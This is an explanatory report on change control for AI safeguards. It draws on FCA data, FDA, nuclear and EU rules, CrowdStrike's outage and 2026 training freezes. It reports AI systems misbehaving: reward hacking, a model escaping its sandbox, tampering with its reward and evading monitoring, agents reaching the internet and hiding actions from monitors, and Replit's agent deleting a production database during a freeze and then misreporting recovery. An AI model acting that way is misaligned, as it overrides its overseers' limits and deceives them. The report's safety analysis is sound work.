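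About 1.6% of the changes led to an incident. That came to more than 13,000 incidents, 14% of which affected customers. Changes accounted for 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents but 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity.

Change advisory boards, one of the main controls on major changes, approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some didn't reject a single one all year. The FCA questioned how effective the boards were and suggested that many might be coordinating what goes out and when, more than inspecting the changes.

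A high approval rate is weaker evidence of careless review than it seems. When harmful changes are rare, even a good reviewer approves nearly everything. If 1% of changes are harmful and she catches 40% of those without wrongly rejecting any others, her approval rate is

$$1 - p \times c = 1 - 0.01 \times 0.4 = 99.6\%$$

The same calculation works for the FCA's figures. The firms made nearly 68,000 major changes, which caused 2,600 incidents. If the boards had caught 40% of the harmful proposals, they would have stopped about 1,700 and still approved more than 97% of the proposals they reviewed.

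Those 1,700 would be about 75 rejections a year for the average firm, so a board that rejected nothing probably wasn't finding many faults in its meetings. It might still have helped if engineers prepared more thoroughly because they expected hard questions, or dropped weak proposals before the board saw them. A firm could check by recording which changes people revised or withdrew because of the board. If there are hardly any, the board is most likely just approving whatever arrives.

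Comparing failure rates between types of change doesn't settle the question either. Major changes had the most scrutiny and a failure rate of 3.8%, more than twice the overall rate. But firms class changes as major because they are risky, and people at the FCA's workshops said these changes were complex and hard to break into smaller parts. The rate might have been higher without review. Emergency changes went through some of the usual checks more quickly and failed only 1.5% of the time, perhaps because staff are careful in an emergency, or because a fault caused by the repair often gets recorded under the incident that is already open.

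Overall, the FCA's evidence supports change control more than the surveys do. Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year had fewer incidents per change than firms with newer ones. Firms that drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge when assessing changes also had fewer incidents. However, smaller and more frequent releases also did better, as DORA's research would predict. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps, the fast, automated delivery that DORA studies, had a slightly higher failure rate, but the FCA thought the sample was too small to be conclusive. The other comparisons also warrant some caution because the sample included only 23 firms.

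### What carries over to AI safeguards

The delay and the bundling should be almost the same at AI companies. Both depend on how many changes need approval and how people respond to waiting, and an engineer adjusting a classifier will respond much like one adjusting a payment system.

The findings about faults carry over much less well, because the surveys and the FCA counted changes that visibly damaged a service. When a classifier threshold is set too high, the chat service stays up, customers get fewer refusals and nobody needs to repair anything, so the change counts as a success by these measures. Anthropic's contractor traffic ran without blocking by biological classifiers for almost a year, and the surveys would not have counted that as an outage.

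The worst harms are also too rare for this kind of study. Suppose one in 100,000 unapproved changes causes severe harm, approval prevents 40% of these harms, and a researcher has records of a million changes, half of them made without approval. She should expect five severe harms among the unapproved changes and three among the approved ones. But about 30% of the time, the approved changes would by chance cause at least as many severe harms as the unapproved ones. She would need far more data to be confident that approval had worked.

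None of this research measured how well approval protects against one person acting alone, like the xAI employee who changed Grok's instructions about Elon Musk and Donald Trump. DORA accepts that nobody should control a change from beginning to end, and recommends peer review partly for that reason. So the evidence against boards isn't evidence against sign-off. A colleague who reads the new threshold and approves it within the hour is signing off in the way DORA recommends.

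The research's implications are less clear for a specialist code owner on a different team. She is outside the author's team, like a board, but she understands the code and can answer quickly, like a peer. DORA thinks boards make errors because people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, and that problem shouldn't apply to her. Changes could still queue for her review, especially if she is the only specialist. DORA would keep boards for coordinating teams and for business decisions such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner. It also advises against treating all changes equally, because reviewers then have too little time for the ones that need concentration. Its guidance is based on the 2019 survey, which predates most AI-written code.

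The biggest gap in the evidence is the catch rate, or how often reviewers notice a harmful change. Neither the surveys nor the FCA measured it, and the 40% in these examples is invented. A company could try to estimate it from its own records by dividing the number of harmful changes that approvers stopped by the total number it knows about. This might work reasonably well for outages, which people notice, but it will tend to overstate the catch rate for safeguards, where harmful changes can go unnoticed. If approvers stop four harmful changes, staff later discover one that got through, and another five are never discovered, the company will calculate a catch rate of 80% when the true rate is 40%.

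## Letting routine changes through within limits agreed in advance

A specialist who approves ten small threshold changes in a year will probably ask the same questions each time, mainly how far the threshold has moved and how many more harmful prompts now get through. The company can have her decide once which answers are acceptable and record them in a *pre-agreed change plan*, a document approved in advance that lists which later changes may go ahead without new approval and which tests they must pass. Changes that fit the plan don't need her review, so she has more time for other changes.

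### A plan for the classifier threshold

Suppose the last full review approved a threshold of 0.50, at which the weapons classifier caught 95% of stored harmful prompts. A plan for later changes might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the plan | Terms |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The blocking threshold of one named version of the classifier |
| Permitted range | 0.45 to 0.52, however many steps the engineer takes |
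| Required tests | The classifier catches at least 94% of 2,000 stored harmful prompts and all 50 on a must-block list, and wrongly blocks at most 2% of stored harmless ones |
| Staged release | 1% of traffic for a day, 10% for a day, then everyone; an hour per stage if the change tightens the classifier |
| Automatic reversal | The system restores the previous threshold if the number of blocks differs from the forecast by more than half, if a must-block prompt gets through, or if logging stops |
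| Return to sign-off | A value outside the range, a failed test, an automatic reversal, a new classifier or chat model, a new group of users, or any setting that no earlier release has used |
| Record and expiry | The safeguards team receives the test results for every change, and the plan lapses after six months |

An engineer who wants 0.52 can have it within days without asking anyone. If she wants 0.55, she still needs sign-off.

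The people approving this plan should accept its range only if they would accept a permanent threshold of 0.52, because any engineer can set that value alone. Changes within the limits have no separation of duties, so the limits should allow no more harm than the company would risk from one careless or dishonest employee.

The size of the test set matters too. With 2,000 harmful prompts, the classifier can miss 20 more than before and still pass. With only 100, one extra miss would use up the whole allowance, and the result would depend heavily on which prompts were in the set. The plan has to be protected code, like the prompts and the program that checks each change.

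A plan agreed in advance can limit changes to numeric settings more easily than changes to text. Nobody can define a permitted range for edits to a system prompt, where adding a single "not" can reverse an instruction. Retraining is also hard to limit in advance. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique for predicting how far a given amount of *fine-tuning* (further training of an existing model) would change a model's behaviour. They doubted that one would appear soon. A plan can get around part of this problem by requiring tests of each retrained classifier before release, but its protection then depends on the quality of those tests.

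### Three legal versions

Regulators have written similar rules for medical devices, nuclear plants and AI products. These rules weren't written for a chatbot's weapons classifier, but they are useful examples because they differ in who sets the limits and who judges whether a change is within them.

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it significantly changes a medical device. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer get that authorisation in advance. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software* reports that the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications and how they will be developed, validated and implemented, and that it assess their impact. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control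 Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the manufacturer can then make those modifications without a new marketing application. For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes on brain scans might get permission to retrain it on images from newer scanners, as long as each version passes a stated accuracy test. That plan wouldn't let the company start using the software to look for tumours.

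The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and National Law Review dates the current version to 18 August 2025. The 2024 version covered AI in general, not only machine learning. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) considered this the most noteworthy difference from the draft.

The US nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, takes nearly the opposite approach. It lists effects that a change must not have, rather than asking the operator to list future changes. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator may alter the plant described in its safety report without a licence amendment if the change leaves the licence's technical specifications alone and meets none of eight criteria. Four cover more than a "minimal" increase in the frequency of accidents, the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two cover new types of accident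 and malfunctions with new results. The last two cover design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material and departures from the methods used to evaluate safety.

The operator applies the criteria itself. It must keep a written evaluation of why each change needs no amendment, and at least every 24 months it sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a report summarising these evaluations.

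This approach is useful for changes that nobody thought to put in a plan. Moving a threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 creates no new type of failure, but a flag that lets some traffic skip the classifier does, so the flag would need sign-off however short the edit. AI companies should also copy the criterion about methods of evaluation. A nuclear operator may change its method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or if the NRC has approved the new method for that use. Without a similar rule, an engineer whose threshold fails the 94% test could switch to an easier set of prompts.

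The EU's AI Act applies its strictest requirements to *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must put such a system through a *conformity assessment*, a check against those requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Article 3, which Pacchiardi and colleagues quote, defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require a new assessment. Under the Article 3 definition, changes planned in the first assessment don't require a new one. Article 43 applies the same rule to systems that continue to learn after release, as long as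 the provider determined the changes at the first assessment and documented them.

For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, apart from biometrics, the provider carries out the assessment itself. So the company that wants to make the changes can also set the limits. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to, points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that first assessment. At the FDA, someone outside the company has to accept the plan. An AI company writing its own plan can't easily reproduce that outside check, but it can at least have the plan approved by people who don't benefit from faster releases.

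CERRE also describes a case similar to changing a classifier threshold. A retailer's HR department uses a settings panel to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. The system's risks may change even though its code and training data are unchanged, and CERRE considers it unclear whether this is a substantial modification. The Commission was still working on guidelines in June 2026.

Providers have some time before this matters in practice. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the requirements for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product safety law, which includes medical devices. The provision that sets these new dates doesn't mention the section containing Article 43, but providers have little to assess until the requirements apply. Most systems already on the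 market by then will come under the requirements only if their design later changes significantly.

### Releasing a change in stages

A change can pass every test and still cause problems for real users. *Staged release* limits the damage by sending the change to a small group first (often called a *canary*), then to larger groups if no problems appear.

Suppose a chat service handles 10 million conversations a day and sends 1% of them to the new threshold for one day. If a fault affects a share $f$ of conversations at random, the chance that it appears at least once among these 100,000 is

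$$1 - (1 - f)^{100{,}000}$$

In 100,000 conversations, a fault that affects one in 1,000 will appear about 100 times, so the company will almost certainly have a chance to notice it. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. For a fault that affects one in 10 million, the chance is only 1%, although it would occur about once a day after full release. A single appearance probably wouldn't lead the company to reverse the change anyway, because one strange answer among 100,000 looks like noise.

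Deliberately triggered faults are worse, because the calculation doesn't apply to them. Perhaps nobody has found the wording that gets past the new threshold on the day of the release, but a month later somebody finds it and uses it in every conversation. A first stage without incidents is therefore very weak evidence about what attackers will do once they know of the fault.

The company can partly make up for this by attacking the new version itself. During each stage, it can run the must-block prompts through the new version on the live servers and ask its testers to look for new jailbreaks.

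The company can also use stored scores to estimate the effect of a threshold change before releasing it. When a threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.52, the only answers newly allowed to continue are those that the classifier stopped with a score above 0.50 but no higher than 0.52. If the company has kept last month's scores, it can count these answers, and the specialist can read a sample of them. The count is an upper limit, since some of those answers would have passed 0.52 a few words later and been stopped anyway. For a retrained classifier, the company would need a shadow deployment and someone to read the cases where the old and new versions disagree.

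### Tightening quickly, loosening slowly

Many companies will want a simpler rule that lets anyone on the safeguards team tighten a safeguard immediately but requires sign-off to loosen one. The rationale is that false refusals are easier to correct than dangerous answers. The rule works well for small changes to a threshold.

It works less well when other systems depend on the safeguard. Suppose an AI company uses a model to read suspicious transcripts and choose which ones staff should see, and the model's traffic passes through the weapons classifier. A stricter threshold could cut the model off whenever it quotes dangerous text. If the surrounding code treats a missing verdict as "nothing found", tightening the classifier disables the monitor for the transcripts that matter most. A stricter filter can also block biologists working on vaccines, or researchers testing the model's defences,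 some of whom find weaknesses that the company needs to fix.

Making a monitor more sensitive can cause staff to find fewer real problems, even if nothing breaks. Suppose staff can read 50 alerts a week. At the old setting, the monitor raises 100 alerts, 10 of them real, so staff who pick alerts at random find about five real problems. At a more sensitive setting, it raises 500 alerts, 12 of them real, and staff find about one.

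CERRE's hospital example shows how an improvement in one system can degrade another. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. The maker of the risk system recalibrates it, as its pre-declared plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward system was calibrated on the old estimates, so its performance may get worse although nobody has changed it. A plan that tests only the changed component would not detect this.

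Requiring sign-off to loosen a filter can also make it slow to undo a mistaken tightening. If an engineer tightens the threshold from 0.50 to 0.40 and the classifier starts blocking chemistry homework, going back to 0.50 counts as loosening. If that needs sign-off, every false alarm leaves the filter stricter for days, and over time it will tend to block too much. Companies can avoid this by measuring looseness from the last fully approved value, so that engineers can return to 0.50 quickly but still need sign-off to exceed the plan's upper limit. The quick return shouldn't apply if the threshold was tightened to stop a jailbreak that would still work at 0.50.

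A better version of the rule would let changes that tighten a safeguard go ahead without waiting for a person to approve them, but still require tests and a staged release. Running a change on 1% of traffic for an hour is a short delay, even for an urgent repair.

### CrowdStrike's lighter route

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). The update was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, so a rule that lets companies tighten protections quickly would have allowed it.

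CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes by which the company changed its software. New code for the *sensor*, the program on each customer's computer, went through automated and manual testing before release to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to all customers. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules, which CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, took a lighter route so the company could respond quickly to new threats. An automatic validator checked them, and they went out without a staged release.

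CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a fault that had been present since February. The definition of a new type of detection rule had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the test rules and the first rules released to customers had a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts any value, so the sensor never read the missing input. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two new rules, one of which required a specific value in that field. The validator was written for 21 inputs and passed the rule. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

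CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but did not fix those that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were online again, close to the normal level.

The rules were configuration data and not code, as CrowdStrike stresses, but they made existing code do something it had never done before. A company that chooses the approval route by file type will make the same mistake with a classifier. Suppose an engineer rushing to block a jailbreak tries to tighten the classifier's threshold but types "0,45" instead of "0.45". Her change will turn the filter off if the server can't read the number and starts without the classifier.

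Sign-off alone might not have prevented the outage, because a colleague reading the new rule would have seen a reasonable request for the last of 21 defined fields. Running the rule on a real sensor would have exposed the problem, and so would a staged release. Machines crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a certain kind of routine notification, so the first group would presumably have started failing within minutes.

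CrowdStrike has since added both, as well as a check that stops the sensor reading past the end of its inputs. New detection rules now go to successively larger groups, with time between them to collect data, and customers have more control over when they receive them.

CrowdStrike said it released the new rules partly because earlier ones had worked. Four had gone out without trouble in March and April, but none had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about it. The sample plan therefore sends a change back for sign-off if it uses a setting that no earlier release has used, so that an engineer can't justify it by citing safe changes that never tested that setting.

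### When small changes add up

Suppose a plan lets the classifier's true-positive rate fall by up to one percentage point. It matters a great deal which version the company compares the new one with. If $v_0$ is the last fully approved version and $v_n$ is the version after $n$ further changes, the plan could require either

$$\text{TPR}(v_n) \ge \text{TPR}(v_{n-1}) - 0.01 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{TPR}(v_n) \ge \text{TPR}(v_0) - 0.01$$

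Ten permitted changes could reduce the rate from 95% to 85% under the version on the left, but under the version on the right the rate can't fall below 94%, however many changes there are.

The nuclear rule seems closer to the version on the left. It requires operators to treat the safety report as already including the effects of earlier evaluated changes. This makes sense in that operators assess each change against the plant as it is now, but read literally, the rule also lets a series of minimal increases add up. The fixed limits in the technical specifications and on the radioactive barriers restrict the total, and the regular reports give the NRC a chance to notice the accumulation.

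Comparing each component with its approved version still isn't enough if several components each have their own plan for routine changes. Suppose the routing code sends 99% of harmful requests to the classifier, the classifier blocks 95% of those, and later monitoring catches half of the rest. About 3.0% of harmful requests then escape every layer. If each component gets slightly worse within its own limits, to 97%, 93% and 45%, the share that escapes rises to 5.4%, an increase of about 80%, though none of the changes needed approval.

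The remedy is to compare the whole system with the last fully approved version every few months and before the plan is renewed. The company should run both versions on the same prompts, including jailbreaks found since approval, and send the prompts through every route users take.

Overall scores can hide important differences. If two versions of a safeguard each catch 95% of 2,000 harmful prompts, each misses 100, but not necessarily the same 100. The new version could have become better at recognising prompts about chemical weapons and worse at recognising those about biological ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing models' answers to individual questions as well as their overall capabilities. They also suggest indirect measures that take less effort, such as how much computing power and data went into the modification, but studies would first need to show that these predict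 changes in behaviour. Their proposal concerns when a modified model should legally count as a new one, and they leave the cut-off to policymakers. A company changing a safeguard has to choose its own cut-off, preferably before it sees the results.

If the current version falls short, the company can return to the approved one or put the accumulated changes through a full review. The reviewer needs to see the total difference from the approved version, because the latest change alone will look harmless. The plan also needs a minimum standard against current attacks, because attackers may have learned to beat the approved version, in which case matching its performance would not be enough.

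## Stopping all changes for a period

Comparing a safeguard with its last approved version helps only if that version deserved its approval. Suppose the engineer finds that, eight months ago, somebody copied the 2,000 stored harmful prompts into the classifier's training data. The classifier may have memorised them, so its 95% score is weak evidence of how well it handles prompts it hasn't seen. Every threshold change since then has passed a test that no longer worked. The engineer's next change might be fine, but the specialist can't tell, because she would be comparing it with a version whose performance is unknown. The company may do better to freeze the classifier and its threshold while it builds a new set of test prompts.

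### When approving one change at a time isn't enough

Approving changes individually makes sense if the existing system is acceptable and approvers have the time and tools to check each change. Because the prompts leaked, the company cannot trust its classifier or its tests.

Approvers can also run out of time. A specialist who can review ten changes a day can just about keep up if nine arrive. If twelve arrive each day, the queue grows by two a day, so after 20 working days 40 changes are waiting. A freeze stops new changes from arriving, but the queue will start growing again when it ends unless the company has used the time to add approvers, automate some checks or cut the number of changes.

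Rebuilding the checks can justify a freeze even when the queue of changes is short. Without a freeze, changes that passed the old tests would have to go through the new ones too, and people would be writing the new tests for a system that kept changing.

Whoever orders a freeze has to decide what it covers, what exceptions it allows, what work people will do during it and what conditions will end it. It should cover settings as well as files, since freezing a safety classifier's code does little if anyone can still change its threshold in a settings panel. The exceptions should allow changes that respond to a jailbreak that starts spreading during the freeze. The work matters most, because if nobody makes repairs, the original problem will still be there when the freeze ends.

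### Anthropic's month without new environments

In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes for roughly a month to its production RL environments, the automatically scored tasks its models train on. It published its account of the freeze on 31 August.

By that spring the company was producing faulty environments faster than staff could filter or fix them. Automated monitors reviewed every environment before and during training runs, but a person had to rule on each flag. Many of the faults allowed *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. In February Anthropic had discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview for this reason. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive caveats to score higher on a reward for honesty. Anthropic restored a copy saved before the model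 learned these habits, and changed the environments.

The company also found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training rewards or penalises that reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and hide the reasoning it acts on. Staff who read the chain of thought for signs of trouble would then learn less from it. Anthropic traced the accident to several misconfigurations in the software behind its environments, and while investigating found other problems in code that had become messy over time. Stricter approval of new environments wouldn't have fixed these faults, because they were already in the system.

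During the freeze, the teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt that software. Environments and their rewards must now follow a common specification, and Anthropic added technical measures to make accidental training on chain of thought less likely. Environment owners tested and repaired their environments. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to be certified again before another training run could use it. The freeze therefore can't have stopped all editing, and owners presumably worked on copies outside production.

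Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only once they were fixed. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, but the company doesn't give a count for each. Broken tasks can be harmful too, as Anthropic has found that tasks a model can't solve without cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour.

The true share of faulty environments may have been higher. Anthropic later reported that human reviewers had dismissed some of the monitors' flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. If $f$ is the share of environments with a flaw, $d$ is the share of those that the monitors flag and $m$ is the share of correct flags that reviewers dismiss, the flawed share left after the repairs is

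$$f \times [1 - d(1 - m)]$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 150 of 1,000 environments are flawed, the monitors flag 80% of the flawed ones, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 10% of those flags. Then 42 flawed environments stay in use, 30 because the monitors missed them and 12 because reviewers dismissed the flags.

Dismissing a flag has the same effect as approving the environment, so it should require the same sign-off. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissals and expects to work more closely with environment owners to make its monitors more precise. The owners know their tasks best, but they also want those tasks back in training, so someone else should make the final decision on whether to dismiss a flag. A second reviewer could reread a random sample of dismissed flags so the company can estimate $m$.

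### Eighty flawed environments

Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments to see what a model trained without these protections would do. Models had reward-hacked some of these environments in actual training runs, and quality reviewers had found the others hackable.

The resulting model was strongly motivated to score well and willing to take potentially harmful actions to do so. Anthropic tested it in scenarios based partly on the summer's security incidents, with another language model simulating the results of every tool it used. It tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, both internal and third-party. It would also tamper with its own reward function, give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on several of its public models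 and on the same model before this training, and none misbehaved as much.

This is good evidence that enough reward hacking in training can make a model dangerous in situations far from the original tasks. It supports removing flawed environments, and so gives a reason for Anthropic's decision to stop and look for them. But it doesn't measure how much the freeze helped. All 80 environments were hackable, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over a tenth of its production mix, and for various faults. The damage might grow steadily with the share of hackable environments, or it might stay slight until the share is quite high, and the experiment can't show which.

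The public models differed from the experimental one in more than their environments. Anthropic found evidence that training aimed at alignment can itself substantially reduce reward hacking, so the public models might have behaved well even if some of their environments were flawed. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on the production environments as they were in March and the other on the certified set from after the freeze.

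Anthropic's spring work on monitoring and reward hacking included more than the freeze. The company calls that work as a whole a major reason its production models are unlikely to pursue rewards in more dangerous ways, but says only that the work "may have" prevented worse incidents. It also suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the incidents that did happen.

### Stopping the training instead

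The pauses that OpenAI announced in 2026 mostly stopped training, while the code around it changed quickly. Anthropic's April freeze stopped changes to the environments, and the company doesn't say that training also stopped.

If a company freezes its environments but keeps training, the model goes on learning from any fault nobody has flagged. Stopping training while still changing the code prevents this, but a mistake in the hurried repairs may not show until training restarts. Stopping both would be safest in the short run, but then nobody could make the repairs.

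After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) described as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

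OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. In the meantime, it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. Other companies should do the same, because a pause that also stops safety research delays gathering the evidence needed to end the pause.

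Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks that summer. It told Axios that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed human review, and others needed a better version of the classifier that detects escape attempts.

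OpenAI paused training for the second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

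Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They succeeded, using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigurations in OpenAI's own services. Some reached the live internet, and some found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it fixed what they found. Under the new arrangement, training has no internet access, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, refers to in the heading "Building an offline world".

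| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to production RL environments | Testing and repairs | Certification of each repaired environment |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models | Lower-risk training | Real-time monitoring, plus manual review for some |
| OpenAI, July and August | Some use of models with tools, some reinforcement learning and the largest planned run | Smaller runs and security work | New security requirements, applied to each workload |
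| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Escape tests and repairs | OpenAI's own judgement after the tests |

The September incident came less than a month after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. The company had already hardened its research environments and tested them by attacking them during the August pause, so its conditions for restarting did not cover at least one way out. The tests during the September pause were probably more thorough, but OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors.

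That conclusion depends on the monitors working. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, described weaknesses found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

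### Replit and the freeze that was only an instruction

Telling people or AI agents not to make changes doesn't remove their ability to make them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit's AI coding agent and had told it that a code freeze was in force. On 18 July he wrote in a post, reproduced by The Stack, that the agent had gone rogue "during a code freeze and shutdown" and deleted his entire database. SFist (2025) reports that in his screenshots the agent admitted ignoring an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

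The agent also said that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of why it deleted the data, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the real cause. It also wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. He said in a later post, carried by LatestLY, that the rollback did work, while Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this should "never be possible". NDTV reported that he offered a refund and promised an investigation. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan changes without touching live code.

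These repairs were sensible because they limited what the agent could access. Lemkin had declared the freeze only in the conversation, so the agent could still delete production data. Stronger wording might have made the agent less likely to disobey, but removing its write access would have prevented the deletion even if it ignored every instruction.

A company can enforce a freeze on its classifier through the deployment check. The servers run only versions and settings in the approved set $A$, so the company stops adding to $A$. It should also remove older versions from the set, except one to fall back on. It needs to make databases and settings panels read-only separately, and let only a few people make the listed exceptions.

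Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has explained in its accounts how much it relied on permissions and how much on staff following instructions. The difference matters more as agents do more of the work, because an announcement at a staff meeting won't reach an agent that is already running.

### Repairs and changes that pile up

A freeze delays good changes along with bad ones. Companies usually make an exception for urgent repairs, but that only helps if somebody knows which repairs are urgent. During its September tests, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the root cause since February, but nobody knew then that it was a security problem, and no new version came out at the time. Although no freeze was involved, a long one could easily have the same result. Someone should therefore reread the waiting changes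 every week or so, in case one has become urgent.

Anthropic's freeze may also have delayed improvements to its models' behaviour. It would have held up new environments that discourage reward hacking along with all the others, unless the company made an exception it hasn't mentioned.

Changes that wait during a freeze form a backlog that can take months to clear. Suppose nine safeguard changes arrive each day during a freeze of 20 working days, and the specialist is too busy rebuilding the tests to review any. When the freeze ends, 180 changes are waiting. If nine a day keep arriving and she can review ten, the backlog shrinks by one a day and takes 180 working days to clear, or about nine months. With a second approver working at the same rate, it would take a little over three weeks.

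If the reviewer keeps working during the freeze, the company will have 180 approved changes ready to release on the same morning. Releasing them together would create the kind of large, tangled release that approval queues already encourage. Releasing them gradually and rerunning the tests along the way would be safer, because each approval assumed a system without the other 179 changes. The company could also ask people to withdraw changes they no longer need. Announcing a freeze far in advance creates a similar rush before it starts, as people try to get their changes in.

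These figures are only illustrative. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said how many changes accumulated during their pauses or whether more faults than usual appeared afterwards.

### Deciding when to end it

Everyone whose work is held up by a freeze has a reason to want it to end. The commercial pressure was considerable in 2026, when both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable model.

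A fixed end date for the freeze is easy to plan around, but it may arrive before the repairs are finished. A condition such as "when we are confident" avoids that problem, but a team under pressure can decide too soon that it has been met. The company should write down a condition that somebody can check, before the freeze begins if possible, and let someone whose own project isn't held up by the freeze decide when to end it. It can also set a date by which that person must review progress, so that the freeze doesn't continue just because nobody has thought to end it.

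For RL environments, the condition could be that a fresh reviewer examines a random sample of certified environments and finds no flaws. If the reviewer recognises every flaw, the sample size $n$ needed to show with 95% confidence that fewer than a share $f$ of a large pool are flawed is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - f)}$$

Showing that fewer than 1% of environments are flawed requires checking 299 of them. If 42 environments in 1,000 were still flawed, as in the earlier example, a sample of only 50 would contain none of them more than one time in ten. The company would then end its freeze wrongly believing that the environments were sound.

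Ending a freeze team by team reduces some of the pressure, because teams that have finished don't have to wait for slower ones. Anthropic did this in a separate security effort that also began in April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers into safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

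A company that restores its workloads one by one should test them again once several are running, because workloads that are safe alone may be unsafe together. OpenAI's agents, for example, found ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated, which testing a single task could have missed.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Publishing the conditions for ending a pause would help. According to Condon, OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, so it could write the conditions for ending the next pause now, while no training run is on hold.

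## Reviewing changes that AI systems write

In the example so far, the engineer has edited the classifier threshold herself. In 2026 she might well describe the problem to an AI agent instead and let it change the threshold, update the tests and open the pull request. The company can apply the same approval rule, but some of the rule's assumptions are no longer true. Changes can arrive faster than people can read them, and the engineer may not understand everything she has submitted. The first reviewer may also be an AI model, perhaps the same one that wrote the code.

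### More changes for each reviewer

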